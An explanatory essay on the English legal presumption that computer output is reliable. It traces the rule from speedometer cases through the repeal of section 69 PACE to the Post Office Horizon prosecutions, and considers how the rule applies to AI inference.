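# Legal and institutional presumptions that automated outputs are reliable, and their application to AI

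## What it means to presume that a machine's output is reliable

A presumption of reliability means that people treat a machine's output as correct by default, until someone gives them a reason to doubt it. The output can be any record, figure, score, classification or statement that someone relies on as true, such as a till total, a breath-alcohol reading or a fraud alert. Criminal courts in England and Wales apply this presumption to computers as a rule of law, while agencies, employers and AI developers often apply it out of habit. It matters most when somebody disputes the output, because it determines who must produce evidence about the machine and who is disadvantaged if there is none.

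Courts could hardly manage without presumptions. The legal commentator David Allen Green (2023) gives the ordinary examples that a court takes a contract as genuine, and a defendant as sane, unless someone shows otherwise. Presumptions are meant to save "the time and expense of proving the obvious", in the words of a New Zealand judge whom *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bohm, Christie and colleagues, 2022) quotes with approval. Green warns that a presumption may assume something unrealistic or demand an unrealistic kind of rebuttal.

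### A till, a cashier and three defaults

Suppose a shop's till log shows £500 more in cash sales than the drawer holds at closing time. The cashier denies taking the money, but prosecutors charge her with theft. An outside supplier owns the till software, and nobody in the case can examine it.

Whatever the court decides about the log, the prosecution carries the legal burden, which is the duty to prove a fact to the required standard (here, theft beyond reasonable doubt) and to lose if the proof falls short. A presumption about the till does not shift that burden. It concerns only one step in the argument, whether the till was working.

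Suppose the court accepts the log unless someone casts doubt on it, as English courts now do. The prosecutor produces the log and calls no evidence about the software. The cashier then has an evidential burden, the lighter duty to produce enough evidence to put a point in issue. The Court of Appeal explained this duty in *Regina v Edwards, Denton and Jackson Hendley Crowley* (2004) with the example of self-defence. A defendant who points to some evidence of self-defence need not prove it; the prosecution must disprove it. For the cashier, "some evidence" might be an engineer's invoice from that week, or a customer's receipt that does not match the log. If she finds such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the till was working. Otherwise, the court presumes that it was, and the jury weighs the log against her account.

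The opposite default, which English criminal law used until 2000, excludes the log unless the prosecution proves that the till was working properly. The court must decide admissibility, which is whether it may consider the log at all, before it decides weight, which is how much to rely on it. Since nobody can examine the software, a strict judge would exclude the log and the case would collapse, even if the cashier did take the money. A lenient judge would require much less proof. *Computer Records Evidence*, guidance from the Crown Prosecution Service, cites a House of Lords decision about this sort of record. A store detective could produce the till rolls if the detective knew how the tills operated and could say that the store had had no trouble with the computer. Such a witness would not know about a fault that left no visible sign, so this default protects the cashier only to the extent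 that judges insist on real proof.

If there were no default at all, the log would be admitted as one more relevant item, and the jurors would give it whatever weight they liked. Having heard nothing about the software, they would probably fall back on their existing belief that tills add up correctly. An unspoken presumption would then replace the explicit one, and nobody would have told the cashier what would displace it.

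Official guidance describes the present English rule slightly differently depending on the source. The CPS says the presumption that the computer was working makes the record admissible. *Computer evidence*, a guide from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, treats evidence about a computer's reliability as a matter of weight. This matters to anyone disputing the output, because they can keep the record from the jury by contesting its admissibility, but if they can contest only its weight, the most they can do is persuade the jury to rely on it less.

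The hearsay rule also bears on the log. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party relies on to prove that its content is true. If a colleague had written "drawer £500 short" and then left the country, the note would be hearsay. According to Seng and Mason's *Hearsay* (2021), courts distrust such evidence because there is no chance to question its source about perception, memory or sincerity. Records that a machine makes without human input mostly escape the rule, because courts class them as "real evidence", like a physical object. Roth's *Machine Testimony* (2017) describes a case in which this led to an odd result. US officers arrested a man near the Mexican border, and he said that they had caught him on the Mexican side. An officer entered satellite coordinates into Google Earth, which placed a marker on the map north of the border. The appeal court accepted that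 a marker placed by hand would have been "classic hearsay", but held that the rule did not apply because software had placed this one. Yet the marker was used to prove the same location as a hand-placed one would have been, and the man could not cross-examine the software that placed it.

### When only one side holds the evidence

Bohm and colleagues, a group of lawyers and computer scientists, accept that the threshold for rebutting the presumption is low in principle, but say it is often impossible to meet in practice, particularly when a large institution runs the system. Lists of known bugs and what was done about them, audit reports, and logs of changes to the software could help the cashier, but the shop and its supplier hold all of these records.

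Disclosure is supposed to help a challenger by requiring the other side to hand over relevant material that it holds, such as error logs. But the challenger generally has to request specific material, and, as Bohm and colleagues point out, someone outside the system is unlikely to know which records would reveal a fault. Even when the challenger knows what to ask for, disclosure can take months. In *Murphy v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2006), a case about a breath-testing device, the defendant knew that the device had been modified. In February 2003 the trial court ordered the prosecution to hand over details of the modifications by 18 March. Further orders in March and April moved the deadline to 14 May, and in July the court ordered the disclosure of more documents.

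The cashier's failure to point to a fault should count for little. A rebuttable presumption makes sense as a way of finding the truth if faults tend to come to light when they exist. Suppose a faulty till leaves a trace that the cashier could find nine times out of ten, and a sound till never does. If she looks and finds nothing, the odds that the till was faulty fall to a tenth of what they were. If only the supplier can see the trace, the cashier will find nothing whether or not the till was faulty, so her failure leaves the odds unchanged. The court applies the same rule in both cases, and in the second it holds her lack of access against her.

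The Law Commission, which recommended the present English rule, saw this difficulty and expected courts to ask for very little from a defendant who could not be expected to produce more. On that reading, the cashier's firm denial, with a clean record and no sign of unexplained money, might be enough to put the till's reliability in issue. But that depends on what the judge takes "very little" to mean, and a judge who thinks computers are dependable will want more. Marshall (2020), in *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable*, argues that this happened in the Post Office prosecutions, where the defendants had an evidential burden and the prosecutor held the error records and did not disclose them.

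Some critics describe the rule as harsher than it formally is. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in law enforcement, calls it a reverse burden of proof, under which the computer is right unless the defendant can prove otherwise. Formally, the defendant only has to raise the issue, which is an evidential burden. The two burdens may be equivalent in practice for someone with no access to the records, but they need different remedies. Better disclosure could fix an evidential burden that is too heavy in practice, but not a rule that required defendants to prove their innocence.

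### Courts and organisations

A presumption that a machine's output is reliable can be legal or institutional. A rule of law lays down a legal presumption, and a court applies it. An institutional presumption exists in an organisation's practice, forms or workload. In the cashier's case, her manager could read the log, deduct £500 from her wages and close the file without the case ever reaching a court. No rule of law requires the manager to accept the log, but the shop's form has a box for the amount of the shortfall and none for a suspected till error, and the manager has other shortfalls to clear before the end of the day.

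*Software code as the witness* (Mason, 2021) discusses *Ferguson v British Gas* (2009), in which the Court of Appeal held that a series of automatic letters British Gas had sent a woman could amount to unlawful harassment. The company's lawyers argued that she should not have taken computer-generated letters as seriously as letters from a person. Lord Justice Jacob replied that real people program the computer and enter material into it. In effect, the company wanted to use its system's output to collect money without being responsible for that output when someone complained.

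An institutional presumption can be harder to overturn than a legal one. A party can rebut a legal presumption by producing some evidence, and the other side must then prove its case. The judge hears both sides, and a higher court can correct a mistake. A manager who presumes that a machine is reliable need not say what evidence would change the decision, and may not have thought about it. Repealing the legal presumption would not change the manager's habit. That habit can also affect the legal case, because an organisation that has treated a shortfall as a debt from the start has had little reason to look for a fault before going to court.

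### Copies, calculations and inferences

How sensible any of these defaults is depends on how the machine produced the output. A till might hold a note that a cashier typed when she gave a refund, a daily total that the software computed by fixed rules, and an alert from a trained model that marks her as a likely thief. A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting it to past examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote.

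In the case of the typed note, the machine only stores a person's words. A court can safely presume that it kept them as typed unless someone alleges tampering. The court needs to test the person who typed them, and the hearsay rule exists for that purpose.

The accuracy of a total depends on the processing as well as the input, and English law treats the two separately. Under section 129 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003, a machine's statement that depends for its accuracy on information from a person is inadmissible unless that information is proved accurate. The section preserves the presumption that a mechanical device has been properly set or calibrated, so a prosecutor who has proved the input can presume that the machine processed it correctly.

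Presuming that a simple device is reliable is reasonable. Roth notes that courts long presumed clocks, thermometers and similar instruments to be correct, and that most of these instruments share certain features. They are simple, people can see how they work, a careless user cannot easily spoil the reading, and manufacturers make them for general use rather than to win lawsuits. A shop till has some of these features and a national accounting network has fewer, though both calculate by fixed rules.

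The alert can be wrong even when the system has not malfunctioned. Roth imagines a crime-detecting system that learns from police classifications of three hundred street encounters and picks up the rule that three handshakes in a row mean a drug deal. The rule might fit all three hundred encounters and still be wrong about the next one. A presumption that such a system was "working" therefore gives little reason to think its answer is right. The useful evidence is validation, which tests how often the system is right on cases that resemble the disputed one but have known answers. PROBabLE Futures adds that even a software expert may struggle to explain how a learning system reached its result, so a right to inspect the program helps a challenger less than it would with a till.

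Existing legal categories do not separate calculation from inference. The CPS sorts computer information by whether the machine processed it as a calculator, recorded it as programmed, or received it from a person, and Mason uses a similar scheme. He mentions another scholar's suggestion of a new category for programs that answer questions in natural language, but thinks their output arguably fits among records that mix human input with software calculation. Both schemes classify information by its source, which is the right test for hearsay, but they were not designed to identify output that a machine has inferred.

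The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on reforming the presumption, distinguishes evidence that software generates from evidence that a device merely captures. It puts AI in the first category and breathalyser readouts in the second, along with text messages. This treatment of breathalysers is hard to defend on principle, because their readouts depend on a calculation with a contestable assumption. As Roth explains, a breath-testing machine converts alcohol in the breath into a figure for the blood, using a ratio that some defence experts say varies from person to person.

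### Authentic, working, true

People who argue about a machine's output are often arguing about different questions. One is whether the output is authentic, such as whether a log came from a particular till on a particular day and has not been altered. Another is whether the machine was working as its designers intended. A third is whether the output is true. If the log shows a £500 shortfall, this is the question of whether £500 was really missing.

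A record can be authentic, and the machine that produced it can be working properly, while the information in it is false. Suppose a colleague keyed in a £50 sale as £550. The log is authentic and the till worked properly, but the extra £500 never existed. Mason gives the example of a cash machine camera whose footage links a suspect to a murder through the time shown on it. The footage may be genuine and the camera in good order, but the case still depends on whether somebody set the clock correctly. Roth describes a breath test taken too soon after the suspect has vomited. The machine can measure alcohol left in the mouth as if it came from deep in the lungs, and so report a false level without malfunctioning.

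A defective machine can also produce a correct figure. Roth's later chapter, *Principles to Govern Regulation of Digital and Machine Evidence* (2024), describes an expert's review of the software in the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine that several American states use. The expert documented 19,500 errors, nine of which he believed could affect a reading. The court ordered changes to the program for the future but declined to exclude the reading, partly because the expert could not say with reasonable certainty that the errors had made it false in that case. Unlike the cashier, the challenger had an expert who had examined the code, but he still could not show that the machine's faults had made the reading wrong.

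The English presumption covers only whether the machine was working. A court that relies on it in the cashier's case still has to decide whether any money was missing, and then whether she took it.

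## The English presumption that computers work correctly

The English presumption that computers work correctly comes from a rule that judges made for watches, speedometers and similar devices. Parliament has never enacted the presumption, but the judges' rule came to govern computers when Parliament repealed a statute that had required proof that a computer was working properly. The usual wording comes from *Phipson*, a practitioners' textbook on evidence. Unless there is contrary evidence, a court presumes that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time". The Law Commission, the official body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, used this wording in 1997, and its reasons make clear that it meant to include computers.

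### From speedometers to breath tests

The early cases mostly concern speeding drivers. In *Melhuish v Morris* (1938), judges let a driver off because nobody had tested the police car's speedometer. *Nicholas v Penny* (1950) reversed that approach. Lord Goddard held that a reading from a watch or speedometer could be prima facie evidence, which a court may act on if nothing contradicts it. The driver was charged with exceeding the limit by 10 mph, which Lord Goddard thought would be a large error for a speedometer. He added that magistrates need never accept evidence they do not believe. Mason, who collects these cases in *Electronic Evidence and Electronic Signatures*, doubts that Lord Goddard meant to create a general presumption of reliability.

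Mason also points out that judges justified the presumption by ordinary experience rather than scientific evidence. In a 1965 South Australian case, the judge reasoned that people would not keep relying on watches, speedometers and hearing aids unless these gave them some help, although most would probably prove slightly inaccurate if tested. This reasoning suits devices whose owners would notice a serious fault, but it applies less well to breath-testing machines because hardly anyone knows their own alcohol level.

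In *Castle v Cross* (1984), the court applied the presumption to the Intoximeter, a breath-testing machine. The textbook *Cross* confined the presumption to instruments of a kind commonly known to be in working order more often than not, while another textbook, *Phipson*, set no such limit. According to the Law Commission's consultation paper *Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1995), the court approved *Phipson*'s version and did not consider whether Intoximeters are commonly known to work. Later editors of *Cross* maintained that some limit of this kind is necessary. Mason (2025) agrees in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, and argues that the presumption properly covers only classes of instrument that courts accept as generally trustworthy. On that view, a prosecutor could not rely on it for an unfamiliar accounting system without first showing that such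 systems usually work.

### Section 69

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 reversed the default for computers. It stood in the part of the Act headed *Documentary Evidence in Criminal Proceedings* (1984), and it kept a statement in a computer-produced document out of evidence unless the party relying on it showed two things:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
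- The computer was operating properly at all material times, or any fault it had did not affect the production of the document or the accuracy of its contents.

A party could prove these points with a signed certificate or by calling a witness. The prosecution had to prove them beyond reasonable doubt and could not rely on the common law presumption.

Section 69 sometimes decided cases. In *Cochrane* (1993), prosecutors wanted to prove that someone had made a series of withdrawals from a cash machine. The machine paid out only after a separate mainframe computer had matched the customer's PIN, and the prosecutors had no evidence that the mainframe was working. The conviction was overturned on appeal. *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* (Christie, 2023) recounts the case of a police officer named Munden, who reported money missing from his account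 to his bank. A magistrates' court convicted him in 1994 of trying to defraud the bank. His conviction was overturned on appeal because the bank refused to supply evidence for its claims about its computers. Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, believed that many if not most of the victories in such cases had depended on section 69.

### How the House of Lords relaxed the conditions

In *R v Shephard* (1993), the case of the store detective and the till rolls, the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that section 69 applied to all computer documents, whether or not they were hearsay. A party therefore had to call some evidence that the computer was working. But Lord Griffiths thought that courts would rarely need an expert, because a witness who knew what the computer was supposed to do could usually say whether it was doing it properly. Michael Turner, a forensic computer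 examiner, wrote to the trade press that the law would now follow the dictum "it's been printed by a computer, so it must be true".

Christie slightly overstates the point in saying that *Shephard* made the section ineffective as a safeguard, since Munden's trial came more than a year later. Prosecutors still had to find somebody to vouch for the computer, and a bank or supplier that would not cooperate could cause the prosecution to fail.

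*DPP v McKeown* (1997) concerned an Intoximeter with a faulty clock. Expert evidence showed that the fault did not affect the alcohol reading, but the Divisional Court excluded the printout because the prosecution could not prove that the whole computer was functioning properly. The House of Lords reversed that decision. It held that the prosecution needed only positive evidence that the computer had properly processed, stored and reproduced the information it received, which the clock did not affect. Lord Hoffmann remarked that "one needs no expertise in electronics" to know whether a computer is working properly. That is plausible when a clock shows the wrong time, but not when an error leaves every screen looking normal. Mason compares the remark to saying that nobody needs to know the chemistry of ink to tell whether writing works, even though someone can write nonsense in good ink.

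### The Law Commission's case for repeal

The Commission provisionally proposed repealing section 69 in 1995. In its final report in 1997, it recommended repeal, listing five problems with the section and concluding that it served no useful purpose. Christie, a software testing consultant, later went back to the technical sources the Commission had quoted in support.

The Commission argued that section 69 was aimed at the wrong errors. It quoted Colin Tapper, an Oxford law professor, as saying that most computer errors are either "immediately detectable" or come from wrong data that somebody entered. Christie found that Tapper wrote this while criticising a civil statute as too lax, because it admitted computer records without requiring that whoever supplied the information knew it to be true. Christie also objects that an error people notice at once is unlikely to reach court. The errors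 that cause wrongful convictions stay hidden. Even at face value, Tapper's sentence is a reason to add a check on what people enter, but not to stop checking what the computer does with it.

A better argument was that computers had become too complicated to certify. In a 1995 trial at Isleworth Crown Court, the prosecution's evidence came from computers linked to others in four English towns or cities and one in Oklahoma. The court spent 15 to 20 hours of the five-week trial on the requirements of section 69. The Commission quoted Stephen Castell, who had reported to the Treasury on computer evidence. It also quoted a 1982 book by Alistair Kelman and Richard Sizer, who doubted that a data-processing manager could know whether a large system was working.

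Castell, Kelman and Sizer wanted something different from what the Commission proposed. Castell recommended considering repeal, but not "in isolation". He wanted an official body to draw up standards for the design, security and management of computer systems. Kelman and Sizer proposed a seven-part sworn statement covering matters such as how the software had been tested, who logged its updates and how the printout was produced. Castell and Kelman both told Christie that the Commission had misrepresented them. The Commission was right that a manager's certificate could be worth little. But repeal does not make a large system easier to examine, and it leaves defendants to find the faults, though they usually know less about the system than the manager did.

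The third problem was that someone who receives a computer document may know nothing about the computer that produced it. Paul Boateng, the Home Office minister who took the repeal through the Commons, gave the most persuasive examples. Prosecutors could not certify a computer that belonged to the defendant, and a defendant might be unable to use a record that would clear him. The Commission again relied on Tapper's comments about civil cases, although the same article called the position in criminal cases "satisfactory". Christie asks why the Commission worried about parties who could not vouch for a record but not about defendants who could not challenge one. The Commission could have addressed Boateng's examples with a narrower reform, exempting records from other people's computers and keeping section 69 for a prosecutor's own system.

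The Commission also thought it illogical that section 69 applied when a party put a printout before the court, but not when an expert relied on the same printout in reaching an opinion. Christie finds it surprising that the Commission did not explain why both kinds of evidence should be admitted without asking whether either was reliable. The remaining problem on the list was the Divisional Court's ruling in *McKeown*, which the House of Lords had already overturned.

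The 1995 paper also included the complaint that defence lawyers were raising "smoke-screens" by cross-examining at length about the general fallibility of computers. The Commission left this out of its 1997 list, although it still expected repeal to save court time. Christie suspects that the Commission knew the argument would not survive scrutiny, but he has no direct evidence of why the Commission dropped it.

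Finally, the Commission pointed out that Scotland, New Zealand, the United States and Canada managed without a special regime for computer evidence. But according to its footnotes, some Canadian courts had admitted computerised bank records only on proof that the system was reliable, and Queensland, Victoria and the Australian Capital Territory set special conditions for computer evidence. Courts without a statute like section 69 therefore did not always take a computer's reliability for granted.

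The Commission said in 1995 that disclosure and the judge's power to exclude evidence that would be unfair to admit would protect defendants who could not know whether a computer had been working. Both protections failed many of the defendants prosecuted over Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system.

### The consultation and the Post Office

In 1997 the Commission reported that the vast majority of those who commented on repeal supported it. It named five organisations that had complained about the trouble section 69 caused: the Crown Prosecution Service, the Post Office, the telephone company BT, the tax authority and the trade department. Most of these brought prosecutions themselves. Christie found no mention of advice from the British Computer Society, the Royal Academy of Engineering or any similar body. In its account of the responses, the Commission also did not discuss how complex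 software behaves. Christie concludes that the Commission had wanted repeal from the start. His evidence of selective quotation is strong, but lawyers who had misunderstood their technical sources could have written the same report.

The Commission gave most attention to an objection from David Ormerod, then a law lecturer at Nottingham. He cited *Dillon v R* (1982), in which a prison officer was prosecuted for negligently letting prisoners escape. The Privy Council said that the prosecution could not rely on a presumption that the prisoners had been in lawful custody, because courts will not presume facts central to an offence. Ormerod argued that courts should likewise not presume that a computer was working when its output is central to the case. The Commission replied that courts had often let breath-test readings prove a central part of the prosecution case, and that *Dillon* concerned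 the regularity of official acts, not the working of machines.

Christie says that this reply abandoned the Commission's only foundation, because the Commission had based its 1995 proposal on the presumption of regularity. That overstates the point, since *Nicholas v Penny* and *Castle v Cross* support a separate presumption about instruments. But those cases do not explain why a rule for a speedometer should extend to a network of computers. All the Commission had written about that step was that "we see no reason why it should not apply to computers".

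The Post Office (1995) supported the repeal in two letters to the Commission. The later claim to Parliament that it had asked for the repeal is therefore partly right. In July, the head of its criminal law division wrote that section 69 was "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and that there should be a presumption that the machine was working. In October, the Post Office explained that many subpostmasters, who run local branches, now kept their accounts on a computer. The subpostmaster was often the only person who could give the evidence that section 69 required. The Post Office might therefore be unable to prove theft or false accounting against a subpostmaster who would not give that evidence.

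But the Post Office was responding to a consultation, and the Commission had proposed repealing section 69 before either letter. The Commission had received complaints about the section in 1988 and 1989, during its work on computer misuse, and Castell had recommended in 1987 that the government consider repeal. The Post Office supported the proposal and told the Commission that it wanted to use the new rule against subpostmasters.

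### Repeal

In December 1998, Lord Williams of Mostyn, a Home Office minister, described the Commission's report as "thorough and comprehensive" (Hansard, 1998). The government then added the repeal to a bill on youth justice and criminal evidence. When a Commons committee considered it on 29 June 1999, Boateng compared computers to traffic lights and speedometers and joked that only an eight-year-old could reliably explain how a computer works. The committee accepted the clause without debating how often software fails. On 26 July, Lord Williams asked the Lords to agree, again presenting the repeal as the Commission's recommendation (Hansard, 1999).

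Section 60 of the *Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999* contains only the repeal, which took effect in 2000. According to the Act's official explanatory notes, the result is that "the ordinary law on evidence will apply to computer evidence". That law includes the common law presumption that computers work correctly.

### What people put into the computer

The presumption does not establish that the information somebody entered was true. The hearsay rules deal with that, and Parliament rewrote them in the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*, following the Law Commission's 1997 report. Under section 114, a court can admit hearsay if a statutory exception or a surviving common law exception covers it, if all the parties agree, or if admitting it is in the interests of justice.

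Section 117 is the statutory exception for business documents. Suppose a warehouse clerk records in a stock system that forty laptops arrived on Tuesday. The prosecution can use the entry to prove the delivery without calling the clerk if:

- someone created or received the record in the course of business;
- the clerk knew about the delivery at first hand, or may reasonably be supposed to have known; and
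- anyone who passed the information along received it in the course of business.

If a record was prepared for a criminal investigation or trial, the prosecution must usually also show that the person who supplied the information is unavailable for a recognised reason, such as death or illness, or cannot reasonably be expected to remember the details. The court can still exclude the record if its reliability is doubtful because of its contents, its source, or the way the information was supplied or the document was created. A party can use this separate ground to challenge a computer record, but must persuade the judge that the doubt is real.

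Section 129, which governs statements that the machine itself makes, is stricter than section 117. If the stock system multiplies forty laptops by a price of £900 and reports stock worth £36,000, the prosecution must prove that both the clerk's count and the price were accurate. Section 117 requires only that the clerk was in a position to know, so it would be satisfied even if the clerk saw the delivery and miscounted the laptops.

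Section 129(2) preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. Without that presumption, a defendant could argue that a speed camera's reading depends on settings a technician entered, and that the prosecution must therefore prove those settings in every case. The subsection does not mention computers or whether their software works. It therefore gives little support to the wider presumption that computers work correctly, which still rests on the common law and on the Commission's view of what counts as a mechanical instrument.

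### Civil cases

Section 5 of the Civil Evidence Act 1968 set special conditions for computer records in civil cases sixteen years before section 69. In the passages the Commission relied on, Tapper was criticising section 5. In a 1993 report on civil hearsay, the Commission concluded that "it is not possible to legislate protectively" for computer evidence. The Civil Evidence Act 1995 repealed the conditions and ended the general exclusion of hearsay in civil cases. Lawyers in civil cases now argue mainly about how much weight a computer record deserves.

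The Commission relied on its conclusion about civil cases when it considered criminal trials. The comparison is weak, because a civil claimant need only prove that a claim is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption can still matter in a civil dispute. Mason, who represented the customer in *Job v Halifax* (2009), a case about cash machine withdrawals, recalls that it came up in the closing speeches.

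### Rebutting the presumption

According to the explanatory notes, once there is evidence that a computer may not have been working, the party relying on its output must prove that it was. In 1995 the Commission said a prosecutor would have to do so beyond reasonable doubt. Marshall, Christie and colleagues (2021) state the same rule in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*. A defendant who relies on a computer record would presumably have to prove only that the computer was probably working, the standard the Commission expected for defendants under section 69.

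How much evidence a challenger needs is less certain. The Commission thought that "very little" might be enough from a defendant who could get no more. Mason thinks it should be enough to cast some doubt on the evidence, or to question whether the system belongs to a class of reliable devices. The challenger's evidence need not be technical. His textbook cites *DPP v Spurrier* (1999) to show that a breath-testing machine may have been faulty if the driver showed none of the usual signs of drink, which a police officer or a passenger could describe. A subpostmaster had no equally visible sign to point to if an accounting system reported money missing.

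Few judgments settle these questions. The phrase "very little" comes from a law reform report, which does not bind a judge. In *McKeown*, the House of Lords explained what it means for a computer to work properly, but it was interpreting a section that Parliament has since repealed. Mason credits the lawyer Graham Smith with pointing out that, outside road traffic cases, there is little or no case law in which a party has expressly relied on the presumption. The presumption can still matter, because a prosecutor can benefit from it without mentioning it. Mason argues that this happened at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, a subpostmistress, where the prosecutor told the jury that Horizon was "clearly a robust system".

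## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. For more than a decade it prosecuted subpostmasters for thefts that it inferred from Horizon's figures. *The Post Office* (Guildhall Chambers, 2024) gives an estimate of 736 people prosecuted by the Post Office between 2000 and 2014. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024) puts the number convicted between 1999 and 2015 at over 900. The totals differ partly because some counts include cases that other authorities brought. *Computer says 'guilty'* (Green, 2021) quotes the barrister Paul Marshall as saying that in almost all the cases the only evidence was a shortfall shown in Horizon.

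### From a transaction to a debt

Horizon recorded each transaction at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. Subpostmasters counted their cash and declared it every day. At the end of each trading period, which was a week at first and later four or five weeks, they had to complete a statement of the branch's accounts before the branch could start a new period.

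Horizon had no function for disputing a figure, as the Court of Appeal explained in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021). A subpostmaster whose cash fell short could put in their own money or ask the Post Office to deduct the sum from future pay. They could also challenge the shortfall through a helpline, but the Post Office still treated it as an undisputed debt. Some subpostmasters who could not pay declared cash they did not have. This was false accounting, a crime they could commit without having taken any money.

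A recording fault could create such a debt when no money was missing. If a customer paid in £500 and the system recorded the deposit twice, the drawer would hold £500 more but the system would show £1,000 more, so the subpostmaster would appear to be £500 short. A real fault, the Callendar Square bug, worked in a similar way. It stopped a branch's terminals from sharing their records properly, so a cash transfer that staff had made once could be counted twice.

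Fujitsu staff could also insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it, so a subpostmaster checking the accounts would have found a transaction under their own name that they could not remember.

The Post Office told subpostmasters that they had to make good every shortfall. In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who heard the subpostmasters' group action, found that this misstated their contracts. He called the Post Office's letters to one subpostmaster "oppressive behaviour".

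### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

Internal documents show that by November 2000 some Post Office staff believed that Horizon was causing discrepancies. In April 2001 a Fujitsu fault record described "phantom" sales at several branches. Royal Mail engineers had visited one branch and seen the phantom transactions. Fujitsu still blamed the people operating the tills, a conclusion that Fraser found entirely unsupportable.

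In 2010 Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, which was then affecting about 40 branches. The bug could make a branch appear to balance when it had a loss or a gain, and nobody had told the branches about it. A note prepared for the meeting warned that publicity could affect ongoing court cases and give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon". One proposed solution was for Fujitsu to change the branches' figures, but the note warned that this might raise questions about tampering.

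In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office accountant, wrote an internal report defending Horizon. He considered commissioning an independent review but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose the review in court. He wrote that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. His report went to the Post Office's head of criminal law, among others. Ismay may well have believed that Horizon was sound, but part of his evidence was the record of successful prosecutions. Many of those convictions depended on Horizon's figures, so they could not show that the figures were right.

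The Post Office had the means to check Horizon's output. Fujitsu kept an audit record of every keystroke in every branch, and the Post Office had a contractual right to any information Fujitsu held about Horizon. But retrieving audit data took time and money, and in disputes the Post Office usually relied on its own management reports. Fujitsu also kept two sets of fault records, one for individual incidents and one for known errors. Fraser heard no evidence that the Post Office had disclosed either set in any civil or criminal case before the group action.

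### Lee Castleton's civil case

Lee Castleton ran a branch in Bridlington, Yorkshire, where Horizon showed shortfalls of more than £25,000 in early 2004. He rang the helpline 91 times and asked the Post Office to find out what was wrong with the computer. The Post Office suspended him and then sued him for the money. By the trial in December 2006, he could not afford a lawyer and represented himself.

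Normally someone who claims a debt has to prove it. In *Post Office Ltd v Castleton* (2007), however, Judge Richard Havery held that the accounts Castleton had signed were an agent's statement of what he owed the Post Office. Castleton therefore had the legal burden of proving the accounts wrong, without Fujitsu's records of known errors. A Fujitsu engineer testified that she had found no sign of a fault at his branch. After the trial she wrote to colleagues that Fujitsu had failed to disclose relevant evidence, including some system event logs.

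The judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly and that the shortfall was real. He ordered Castleton to pay. The Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, more than ten times the debt, bankrupted Castleton. The Post Office's solicitor had recorded that it was continuing the case to defend Horizon and send a message to other subpostmasters.

The judge did not need a presumption about computers to reach this result. The signed accounts also placed a burden on Castleton, and it was heavier than the evidential burden the presumption would have given him.

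The Post Office had settled an earlier civil claim, against Julie Wolstenholme. In 2003 an IT expert, Jason Coyne, examined the Horizon system at her branch in Cleveleys, Lancashire, and wrote a critical report. According to Computer Weekly, the trade magazine that first reported the scandal, the Post Office tried to persuade him to change his views. When he refused, its lawyers advised that its claim would probably fail. The Post Office paid Wolstenholme on condition that she kept her problems with Horizon confidential. Castleton therefore went to trial three years later without the evidence from her case.

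### Seema Misra's trial

Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. After an audit in January 2008, the Post Office charged her with stealing about £74,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and went on trial at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

Her lawyers repeatedly asked for information about Horizon's faults. They also asked the court to stop the case because they had not received enough for a fair trial, but the judges refused. The Court of Appeal later said that, as far as it knew, the Post Office had not disclosed either of Fujitsu's sets of fault records in her case or in any of the other 41 before it. Her expert, the computer scientist Charles McLachlan, could suggest ways Horizon might have gone wrong, but without the records he could not show that any of them had happened in West Byfleet.

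The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, who rejected McLachlan's suggestions and vouched for the system, partly on the basis that it worked well elsewhere. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. A Post Office lawyer then emailed colleagues that they had defeated "an unprecedented attack on the Horizon system". He hoped the verdict would deter other defendants from blaming Horizon.

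Misra had met the requirement for challenging the presumption by making Horizon's reliability a live issue, with an expert to support her, so the prosecution had to prove that the system was working. In practice, the jury heard one expert who had access to Fujitsu's knowledge and another, McLachlan, who had to guess at it. The case against Misra looked stronger each time McLachlan failed to find a fault, although he had no access to Fujitsu's records of faults.

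Jenkins knew about faults that the jury did not hear about. Less than two weeks before the trial, he had written a paper on the mismatch bug. That bug affected the new online version of Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in 2010, so it cannot have caused losses at Misra's branch before 2008. But evidence of it would have shown the jury that Horizon could lose track of money without alerting the branch, and that Fujitsu and the Post Office could know this and keep quiet.

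In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had breached his duties as an expert witness by not revealing bugs he knew about. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained those duties to him. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but did not give Clarke's advice to Misra's lawyers until 2020.

### How the courts and Parliament overturned the results

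Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, and 554 others sued the Post Office in a subpostmasters' group action that brought Horizon's records into court. The claimants estimated their losses from alleged shortfalls at about £18 million. The parties settled for £57.75 million at the end of 2019, and most of the money went on legal costs and repaying the investors who had funded the case.

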